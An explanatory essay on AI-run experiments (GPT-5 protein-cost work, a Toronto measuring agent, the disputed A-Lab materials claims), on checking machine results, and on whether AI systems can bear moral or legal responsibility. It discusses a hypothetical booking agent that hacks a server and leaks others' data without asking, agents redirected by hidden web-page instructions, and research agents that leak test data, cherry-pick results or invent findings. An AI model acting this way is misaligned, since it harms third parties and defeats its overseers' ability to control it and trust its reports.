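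People chose the goal of lowering the cost per gram of a protein that glows green. The glow suits automation because a machine can calculate how much protein a well contains from the well's brightness.

In each round, GPT-5 wrote recipes, 78 to a plate. Software checked that the recipes used available ingredients in possible amounts, and converted them into runs of robot procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written. The robots dispensed the ingredients for each recipe into four wells, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

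The project took six months and six rounds, and people made changes along the way.

| Round | Plates | Recipes tested | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Set the goal and the rules, and changed some ingredient solutions after GPT-5's notes pointed out inconsistent results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Had GPT-5 rank the extra ingredients it wanted |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Supplied some of those ingredients |
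| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA template and the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper that held the cost record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept roughly the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Wrote criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

These rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 recipes. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in their results, but more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger figures. These may include plates outside the six rounds, such as repeat tests, but neither source explains the difference. OpenAI also calls the 36,000 "reactions" in one place. If they are separate recipes and each filled four wells, there would be about 144,000 reactions.

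The lowest cost was $422 per gram, 40% below the earlier record of $698. Smith and colleagues achieved it by running the best recipes from the fourth round onwards by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The record recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates. The earlier record also came from tubes, so the comparison is reasonable, although the $698 figure comes from another group's paper rather than a side-by-side test.

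About half of the improvement came from higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture. The new recipe makes 27% more protein per litre, and its cost per litre works out at about $1,280, down from $1,676. Lysate and DNA account for over 90% of the older recipe's cost, so most of the saving on the mixture must come from using less of them. But the laboratory's standard procedure fixed both amounts. GPT-5 contributed by finding chemicals and concentrations that still gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA, with help from people who had improved both ingredients.

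It is hard to say how much GPT-5 helped, because results jumped in the fourth round, just after people had changed the DNA, the lysate, GPT-5's tools and the information it could read. GPT-5 did suggest several ingredients that were important to the older recipe's low cost, such as ribose and potassium phosphate, before it had access to the record-holding paper. However, Smith and colleagues did not give the same plates to an ordinary optimisation program, so the study does not show whether a language model was better than a cheaper search method.

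The automated part was reliable. After running the 480 plates, the team discovered basic design errors in only two. In one, a unit-conversion mistake meant the wells contained only glucose and ribose. But the recipes may not transfer to other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

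### An agent runs the measurements in Toronto

In November 2026, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, a team based at the University of Toronto, reported almost the opposite division of labour in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. People handled the chemicals, and an AI agent ran the measuring instrument and interpreted the results. The team wanted to find the best oxidant for joining pairs of p-toluidine molecules into a dye.

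Liu and colleagues used a plate with 28 wells, which held four controls and six oxidant systems in four amounts each. They say in one place that the agent proposed this design and chemists reviewed it, and in another that humans designed the plate, so it is safest to treat the design as joint work. Chemists added every ingredient with hand-held pipettes, left the plate to react for 16 hours, filtered the samples and put them into the instrument, which separates the substances in a sample and measures the mass of their molecules. The chemists also set the limits of the search, including its aim, the wells the agent could use and the number of measurements it could make.

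Within those limits, the agent decided the order of the measurements, interpreted each result and chose which wells to measure again. In the longest period without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results. It also noticed that two wells had probably failed because the sample had not transferred properly, and neither produced usable data.

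The agent identified the dye from several kinds of evidence and found that potassium permanganate produced far more of it than any other oxidant. Measuring only how much starting material had disappeared would have led to a bad choice, because some oxidants used up nearly all the p-toluidine but turned little of it into dye. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and agreed with it. The team made a pure sample of the dye, which gave the same signals, and a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software also ranked permanganate first.

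The best amount of permanganate is less certain, because the chemists prepared only one well for each condition. As the amount doubled from one well to the next, the dye signal was 30%, 78%, 27% and then 100% of the highest value. The dip might be real chemistry or a mistake with one well, and only repeating the reactions would show which.

The experiment also didn't test whether the agent could decide which wells to skip, because about 20 minutes after approving the search, the researcher asked it to measure every well. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulations in which the agent could see the stored result for a well only after selecting it. With eight or more measurements, the agent always identified the best well, and it typically reached it at about the seventh measurement. Picking wells at random would take 14.5 measurements on average.

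Random choice is easy to beat. The best well contained the largest amount of its oxidant, so a chemist who first tested the largest amount of each of the six oxidants would have found it within six measurements. That rule is easier to think of in hindsight, but Liu and colleagues agree that a fair test would include simple rules and standard optimisation programs. They present the simulations as evidence that the approach can work, and do not claim it is more efficient than the alternatives.

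### Who did what

In the table, "both" means that people and machines each did a substantial part of the step. "Measuring" refers to whoever ran the instrument.

| Step | Adam | Robin | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Proposing ideas | Machine | Machine | Machine | Both |
| Choosing the experiments | Machine | Both | Machine | Both |
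| Turning plans into instructions | Both | Human | Both | Both |
| Preparing and loading materials | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Carrying out the experiment | Machine | Human | Machine | Human |
| Measuring | Machine | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing the results | Machine | Both | Machine | Machine |
| Revising the plan | Machine | Machine | Both | Machine |
| Confirming the findings | Human | Human | Both | Human |

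People did the pipetting in the Robin and Toronto projects because those laboratories lacked the hardware to automate it. Suitable machines exist, since Ginkgo's robots do very similar work when they put small amounts of liquid into wells. Liu and colleagues name sample preparation as the next task for the agent to direct, whether a person or approved automation carries it out.

Preparing the materials is harder to automate. To make the lysate, Ginkgo's staff grew bacteria in 5-litre vessels, washed, froze and thawed them, then broke them open and spun out the debris. They also dealt with ingredients that would not stay dissolved. A machine can help with each step, but linking the steps would be expensive for a laboratory that needs only an occasional batch. OpenAI acknowledges that such practical details still "need experienced operators".

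People also do some steps for reasons other than missing hardware. Robin's software could not write a procedure precise enough to follow at the bench. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot procedures because they wanted GPT-5 to work on the biology instead of debugging. Researchers repeated the robot Adam's tests by hand to check its results.

All four projects also involved small volumes of liquid and properties that an instrument can measure in hours or days. They show that a machine can test an idea in experiments of this kind without a person carrying out the test. They are weak evidence about surgery, where a robot's surroundings would be much less orderly.

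Even with better robots, someone would still have to choose the goal. Smith and colleagues' cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, but another that cost $430 made more than twice as much protein in the robots' plates. A company that works in tubes would prefer the cheaper recipe, and a laboratory that runs thousands of small reactions would probably prefer the other. More measurements could make the costs and yields more certain, but they would not determine which customer the project should serve.

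The Toronto researcher made a similar choice by asking for every well. Finding the best oxidant quickly and learning how all of them behave are aims that require different experiments. An AI system could suggest either aim. If it pursued one without asking anybody, the laboratory's time and money would go to a purpose that none of the people funding the work had chosen.

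## Who checks that a machine-run experiment shows what is claimed?

Robots can mix, heat and measure a sample correctly, and people can still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. The best-known example is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its builders announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Within months, chemists at Princeton University and University College London concluded that it had not made any new materials.

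### What the A-Lab did in 17 days

The A-Lab makes inorganic crystals by mixing powders and heating them until they react. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a run with 58 targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and computer-predicted materials. Calculations had predicted that all 58 would be stable or nearly stable, and 52 had never been made before, as far as the team knew.

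For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and put it into an X-ray instrument. Other software then estimated what the product contained. If the target made up more than half of it, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. If not, another program used the results so far to work out a better recipe.

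The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 130 of them produced their target. It obtained 41 of the 58 targets, 35 with recipes based on the literature and six only after the program had revised the recipes. The team itself obtained two more by regrinding samples or using a hotter furnace.

### How X-rays identify a compound

The atoms in a crystal form layers that repeat at regular distances. X-rays reflect off these layers, and at most angles the reflections cancel each other out. They reinforce each other only when *nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*, where *λ* is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between layers, *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. The instrument sweeps through the angles and records peaks in the reflected intensity. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

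A mixture of two compounds produces the peaks of both, overlaid in one pattern. Chemists work out what a powder contains using Rietveld refinement. A program calculates the pattern that a suspected compound or mixture would produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing and the proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A close match shows that the suspected structure could have produced the pattern, but a different structure might match just as well.

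This was a serious problem for the A-Lab, because many of its targets differed from known materials only in how their atoms were arranged. Two metals in a crystal can occupy fixed, alternating positions (an ordered crystal) or be scattered at random over the same positions (a disordered one). Disorder is common in real materials but hard to model, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures.

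One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen that repeats every 0.42 nanometres. For X-rays of a standard wavelength, 0.154 nanometres, the formula gives a *θ* of about 10.6°, which produces a peak at 21.1° on the instrument's 2*θ* scale. In a disordered crystal, the layers halfway between the repeating ones have the same average composition, and their reflections cancel this peak. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that it belonged to a family of disordered magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. People had helped to make this sample and one other, so automation of the synthesis was not to blame.

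### The critics' case

Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 claimed products and found significant problems with 42. The target supposedly made up more than half of the sample in 36 of the 43. The critics identified four kinds of error among these 36, and some samples had more than one.

| Error | Samples affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly | 18 |
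| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The A-Lab seems to have mistaken a mixture of known compounds for a new phosphate of potassium, titanium and chromium. Its fit to the diffraction pattern left several peaks unexplained, all of which matched chromium oxide, a common impurity. A mixture of chromium oxide and a known potassium titanium phosphate fitted the whole pattern better than the supposed new compound did.

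Five other products contained lead and antimony. The critics thought these were probably disordered compounds known since the 1980s and related to the pigment Naples Yellow. One of the five targets required tin and antimony to occupy separate positions. These elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical X-ray patterns.

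By the critics' count, the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. But their main point still holds. Someone who claims to have found a new material has to show that it explains the data better than known materials do, and the A-Lab team had not shown this.

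The supplement to the paper now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* helps explain what went wrong. The fitting program received its list of suspected compounds from other software. It was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. It was not trained to check whether a compound missing from the list would explain the data better. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the fitting was at the level of a complete novice.

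### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he believed confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim is reasonable for an engineering demonstration, but it doesn't help a chemist who wants to know whether the compounds exist.

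The journal published a correction in January 2026, Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say that they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed the A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes. They no longer count the other four, which were inconclusive from X-ray data alone. They also removed a compound that the training data had included by mistake, which would explain why the count starts at 40 instead of 41. They explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

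The team no longer claims that the materials were unknown to science, so the correction settles the argument about novelty, but not the question of what the 36 samples are. These are not the same 36 that the critics' table covers, but the two groups plainly disagree, since the critics accept only three products as matching the predictions. The A-Lab's own team did the re-analysis, although outside reviewers assessed it.

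Part of the dispute is about what counts as making the target. When the A-Lab team suspected disorder, it fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted a success. The critics argued that often only the order distinguished the target from a known material. Reanalysing the same X-ray patterns is unlikely to show whether elements as similar as tin and antimony are ordered. Neutron diffraction might, because it can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

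### A machine that judges its own results

An experiment supports a claim only if the instrument works, the analysis is correct and the background assumptions are true. In the A-Lab dispute, the critics objected to the analysis and to two assumptions, but not to the X-ray instrument. The assumptions were that the metal atoms would be arranged in an ordered way in the crystal and that a compound missing from a database is new.

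Checking an experiment can lead in a circle. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute among physicists that began around 1970, when Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. This counted against Weber only if their detectors were good enough. The obvious sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result, but the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and argued that experiments alone had not ended the dispute. The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. Collins replied that this helps only if the artificial signal is enough like the real one.

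When a machine judges its own results, this circular reasoning can go unnoticed. The A-Lab's software determined whether each sample contained its target, and Szymanski and colleagues took the high success rate as evidence that the predictions were good. But software that misidentifies known compounds as the target will also report a high success rate. Such errors can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab built up a record of 88 reactions and used it to decide which recipes to skip, so a misidentified product could have led it to skip a good recipe.

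The team calibrated the fitting program with three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide in known proportions, and the program recovered those proportions fairly well. This was a sensible test of whether the program could measure the proportions of a mixture, but it did not test whether the system could tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Testing that would have required samples of known disordered materials whose ordered versions were among the candidates.

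### When AI agents do the research

Experiments in research on AI itself run on computers rather than with powders and furnaces. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could get from experiments to sound conclusions. They took two teams' unpublished papers, submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each paper's main question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had internet access, $3,000 for using the model, credits for specialised computer chips and five days, later extended to six. One author from each team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

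Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand expected errors that the agents could not resolve. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing set-up, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent studied how to detect when the data a model receives in use has drifted from its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on one after five. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and both spent less than half of their model budget.

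AI reviewers noticed many of these flaws. The agents could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, and to outside reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance and, much like Nguyen, objected that six failed statistics did not establish the general conclusion. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the human experts rejected the papers outright. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

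This is only limited evidence that AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Checks on specific facts were more clearly successful. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but has not yet run its planned tests with newer models.

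A finished paper can also hide mistakes that its reviewers have no way of seeing. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, describes a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues of two open-source systems that carry out research automatically. They found four faults:

- choosing datasets that favour the system's method
- letting test data leak into training
- using misleading measures of success
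- trying many options and reporting the one that happened to look best

Luo and colleagues needed the systems' logs and code to detect these faults, which were easy to miss in the papers alone. Having a person read only the paper is therefore a poor check, even if they read it carefully. A program that reads the logs could search for test data in the training set.

### How good are human checkers?

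Human experts checked the A-Lab paper before publication but missed its problems. Materials scientists helped write it, and it passed peer review at *Nature*. Another human expert, Palgrave, noticed the problems soon after it was published.

To measure how often its reviewers disagree, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Results that pass peer review also don't always replicate. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results.

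People may also reject a correct result because it contradicts what they know. In 1982, Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but he received a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a model trained on the literature would probably have dismissed the pattern. That may be true, but many human experts dismissed it too.

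### The case for machine checks

If human checkers are fallible, their error rates should be compared with those of machines. A laboratory can measure a machine's error rate by giving it samples whose contents only the testers know. It can also have people check a random selection of the machine's results. If they check 100 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, since at a rate of 3%, 100 results would contain no mistakes only about one time in twenty. Checking a random selection works only if the people can recognise a mistake.

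A second method can catch errors that the first one misses, and a machine can often run both, but the second method has to be sensitive to the mistake in question. The Mg₃NiO₄ sample lacked an ordered arrangement of magnesium and nickel atoms. Measuring how much of each element it contained would probably not have revealed this, because the spacing of its atoms suggests that the two metals were present in exactly the predicted ratio.

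Another laboratory can repeat the whole experiment, using robots if it has them. This is a strong check for faulty equipment and contaminated ingredients, but a weak check on the analysis if both laboratories use the same fitting program.

Laboratories can also combine machine and human checks. Mo proposes automatic checks for every result, human inspection of random samples and anything suspicious, and full human review of high-stakes claims. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group's newer method for analysing X-ray patterns passes ambiguous results to a human expert. This saves a lot of labour, but it would not catch a wrong result that the software classifies as clear.

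### The case for a human checker

AI models may make the same mistakes as each other, in which case a second check adds little, as the earlier calculation with two tests showed. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers were similar in meaning. This is only indirect evidence about checking, because the study tested how models propose ideas. Still, a checking model from another company may be less independent than it appears.

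Experienced scientists also know things that nobody has written down, such as which measurements tend to go wrong and when a curve looks too clean. A model trained on published papers has little access to this knowledge, though some of it can be recorded. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making certain crystals than experienced chemists did.

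A checker also has to judge which details matter. Leeman and colleagues point out that a small mismatch can disprove a claim or barely matter, depending on the question. The missing peak at 21.1° ruled out the ordered crystal, but an unexplained peak of the same size from an impurity might mean only that the recipe needs a small change. A single score for the overall fit can't distinguish these cases, though software could look for the crucial peak once somebody had specified that the question was whether the crystal was ordered. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable human would be needed until AI systems learn to allow for disorder. This is a limitation of current software that better software could overcome.

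Another argument for having people evaluate results would apply even if machines never made a mistake. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan compares automated understanding to using a forklift at the gym, which moves the weights but makes nobody stronger. On this view, science is partly meant to help people understand the world, and they gain that understanding by evaluating results themselves.

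This argument is convincing for research meant mainly to explain something. It is weaker when people mostly want a result they can use, since a drug that works helps patients even if nobody understands why. It also doesn't show that humans must do the checking. Students come to understand many results they have never verified, and scientists could study a finding after a machine has confirmed it. But if nobody practises checking, eventually nobody will be able to tell when the machine has failed, which is a good reason to keep some people in practice without requiring them to check everything.

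### When a machine check is enough

A machine check can be enough if people have stated the claim precisely, have measured how often the check fails on similar cases, and have reason to think its mistakes differ from those of the system it is checking. Those cases need to include the most likely confusions. The A-Lab had a precise claim for each target, but nobody had shown that its software could handle disorder. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, even the claim was hard to specify, because nobody could say in advance exactly what a good answer to an open research question would look like.

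The acceptable error rate depends on how people will use the result. If chemists will remake and re-examine every material on a list before using it, three mistakes in a hundred will waste some of their time. The same error rate would be far too high for a machine that identifies the powder going into a medicine.

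## Can an AI system itself be responsible?

A machine is not answerable for its checks just because a laboratory has good reason to trust them. Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an act only if she controlled it, knew or could have known what she was doing, could recognise and respond to reasons against it, and can answer for it to others. They developed these conditions with people in mind, and *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) points out that traditional accounts describe humans whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences.

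Software may fail to meet the conditions for responsibility because it isn't good enough yet, in which case better software could meet them. Or the conditions may require something, such as feelings, that no amount of skill can provide.

### Four conditions applied to one agent

An example from The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* involves all four conditions. A woman tells her AI agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. Its reasoning record shows it recognised this as a serious step and would normally have asked her first. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

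The agent had some control, since it could have waited until morning. Many philosophers think people can be responsible even if everything they do has earlier causes, such as genes and upbringing. On that view, an agent could be responsible even if its training fixed its choice. A stronger objection is that an agent's control is fragile. A hidden instruction on a web page can redirect some agents, which is more like hypnosis than temptation. Developers can make agents less vulnerable to this, so the weakness is a matter of degree.

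The knowledge condition in List's (2021) *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* requires only that an agent have the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it. The booking agent seems to meet this condition, because its record shows that it recognised the step as serious. But a model can also produce a suitable remark by imitating similar texts. It would be better evidence of understanding if the agent still predicted the consequences correctly when the details changed, and systems can do better or worse at this too.

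List also requires that an agent can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. The booking agent apparently made the judgement and then ignored it. That alone doesn't show it lacks the capacity, since people who know an act is wrong and do it anyway are the clearest candidates for blame. The capacity depends on whether stronger reasons would have stopped it. A tester could repeat the episode with a hospital's server, or with a class that has fifty free places, and see whether the agent waits. If nothing ever changes what it does, it isn't responding to reasons.

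That leaves answering to others. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a machine asked why it did something can at best list the causes, not justify the act. Today's language models readily write justifications, but these may not match what led to the act. Answering to others also includes learning from criticism. If the woman complains and the agent apologises, it may still handle its next task the same way unless it stores the complaint or the developer retrains the model. Better memory would help agents learn from complaints.

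### Consciousness and something to lose

Some philosophers think no improvement of this kind would be enough. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but experience nothing. She argues that something that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it. In her view, an algorithm may have a list of "values" with a weight for each, but it doesn't care about any of them, so it cannot act for moral reasons. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* examines whether the usual conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness.

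Understanding pain may not require having felt it. A surgeon who has never broken a bone can know that fractures hurt and that this is a reason to be careful. Véliz could reply that the surgeon has felt other pains, while software has felt none, and any human example would differ from software in the same way. Her argument also excludes only systems that experience nothing, so it would not apply to a conscious AI, which List regards as very hypothetical.

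The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, gave another reason, which List quotes: nobody can hold a machine responsible, because nobody can punish it. How serious this objection is depends on what punishment is for. Disconnecting an agent prevents further harm, provided that no other copies are running, and retraining may stop it from repeating the act. The threat of losing part of its budget might deter it, if its choices respond to its budget, so designers can partly determine whether a system has something to lose. But if punishment is supposed to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, none of these measures counts unless the system can suffer, which requires consciousness.

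### Accountable without being responsible

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) tries to avoid the question of consciousness. It argues that an artificial agent can do good or evil, and be accountable for it, without having free will, mental states or moral responsibility. "Accountable" here means roughly that the agent is the source of the good or evil, and so the right thing to correct, which is a weaker sense than having to explain oneself and face consequences.

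They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features an observer considers. A language model with fixed settings doesn't change its rules, but the same model with a file of notes that it consults and rewrites arguably does. The observer can then set a moral threshold for those features, which for the booking agent might be never exposing another person's data. They call an agent morally good if it always meets the threshold and evil if it fails to even once.

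This lets people judge a system without first deciding whether it has a mind. But it removes much of what "evil" usually means, because moral criticism is normally aimed at someone who could take it to heart. Calling the booking agent evil would add very little to saying that it leaks data and needs fixing.

A more practical worry is that calling software a moral agent draws attention away from its makers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, examines whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders's view does not imply that the designer stops being responsible, since a program can be the source of a harm while its designer is to blame for releasing it.

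Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, built on Floridi's work in a paper published in November 2025. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, he considers AI systems unfit for blame because they lack conscious understanding, intention and full control over their behaviour, and often cannot explain it. He also thinks the usual conditions for blame make it hard to blame developers and users for harm they neither intended nor foresaw. He therefore concentrates on preventing and correcting harm. In his view, programmers, developers and users share a duty with any sufficiently autonomous AI system to monitor and modify AI systems, and to disconnect or delete them if necessary.

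In the booking case, the agent could stop when it detected the leak and alert the server's owner. The woman could withdraw the agent's access to her accounts, and the developer could block similar intrusions. The advantage is that they could do all this before anyone had settled who was to blame. But when so many people share a duty, each can easily leave the work to someone else, so somebody would have to assign the tasks.

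If the developer neglects her duty, other people can criticise, sue or dismiss her, but if the agent neglects its duty, people repair or delete it, which their own duty already required. The agent's "duty" therefore works like a design specification for developers and doesn't make anyone else answerable for the harm.

### Is an AI system like a company?

Many philosophers accept that a company can bear responsibility beyond that of the people in it. List illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List suggests that treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this mismatch.

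List adds that wanting to blame someone is not enough to establish responsibility, because a hurricane can also cause terrible damage for which no human is responsible. A company is different because it can pursue goals, weigh moral reasons, for example through an ethics committee, and act on its conclusions. None of his conditions depends on what an agent is made of. He argues that if an organisation of people can meet them, an electronic system could in principle meet them too.

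In 2021 he did not claim that any existing system qualified. Today's language models can discuss moral reasons at length, which is part of what he was looking for. The booking agent shows why this is not enough, because the reasons in its record did not determine what it did.

Critics point out that a company can discuss reasons only because its members can, while software has no members. List replies that it doesn't matter where the ability comes from, as long as the company or the system has it. This is a good answer about reasoning, but it doesn't address sanctions. A fine on the ferry company costs its shareholders money and may lead to its managers losing their jobs, so people with the power to change the safety procedures have a reason to do so. A fine on an AI system has no such effect unless the money belongs to someone.

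Shruti Rajagopalan supports the critics' point with legal history in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to modern companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement by acting without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in the position of responsibility.

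List's comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. He cites the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, who deny that robots or collectives are morally responsible. Someone who finds it absurd to blame software may come to think it just as absurd to blame a company apart from its people.

List's practical proposal already allows for some of these doubts. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it, with insurance if necessary. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group fills a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible.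 This seems right about blame, since agreeing by contract to pay for a harm does not make an innocent person guilty of it.

### Legal personality and the victims' fund

Legal personality is a set of rights and duties that the law assigns, such as the right to own property and make contracts and the duty to answer lawsuits. Companies have it, and so does the Whanganui River in New Zealand, even though people don't hold a river morally responsible for floods. A country could therefore grant or refuse legal personality to an AI system regardless of whether the system met the moral conditions for responsibility. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

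In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The main attraction is that victims might be paid more easily. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a woman down, and its maker, owner and software supplier blame one another. If the robot were a legal person with a fund that these companies had paid into in advance, she could claim from the fund without proving which of them was at fault.

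The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant argued against creating electronic persons in a 2017 paper (discussed in Bryson 2018, *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*). They feared that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to a robot whose fund held €1 million. If the robot then caused €10 million of damage, its victims would recover a tenth of their losses, while the company kept its profits.

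Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for what it owes, but they rarely do. Bryson and her co-authors give the example of the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to control the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not recover the money from the member states, because the debts belonged to the Council. An autonomous robot could be a worse case, because there might be no person or organisation behind it to pursue.

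This objection is strong if the fund replaces the liability of owners and makers, but much weaker if victims can claim against them as well as the fund. But then it is hard to see why the robot needs to be a legal person. Compulsory car insurance pays accident victims without making cars legal persons, and robot owners could buy similar insurance. Rajagopalan likewise concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

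An airline has already tried to avoid liability by blaming its chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The Business Times reports that Air Canada described the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for what it told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay.

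*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was decided by a small claims tribunal and concerned a simple chatbot, so it doesn't settle how the law should treat more autonomous agents. But the airline's argument was weak even if the chatbot counted as a separate person. A human employee is a separate person, and the airline would normally have been liable for her wrong answer, just as the bakery is liable for its driver. Air Canada would have needed to show that the chatbot was acting independently of the airline, which is implausible for software answering customers on the airline's own website.

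*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) develops a narrower proposal, in which AI agents are "duty-bearing legal actors". This would be a large change, because the law has so far directed its commands at humans. Even laws that protect animals do so by imposing duties on people.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

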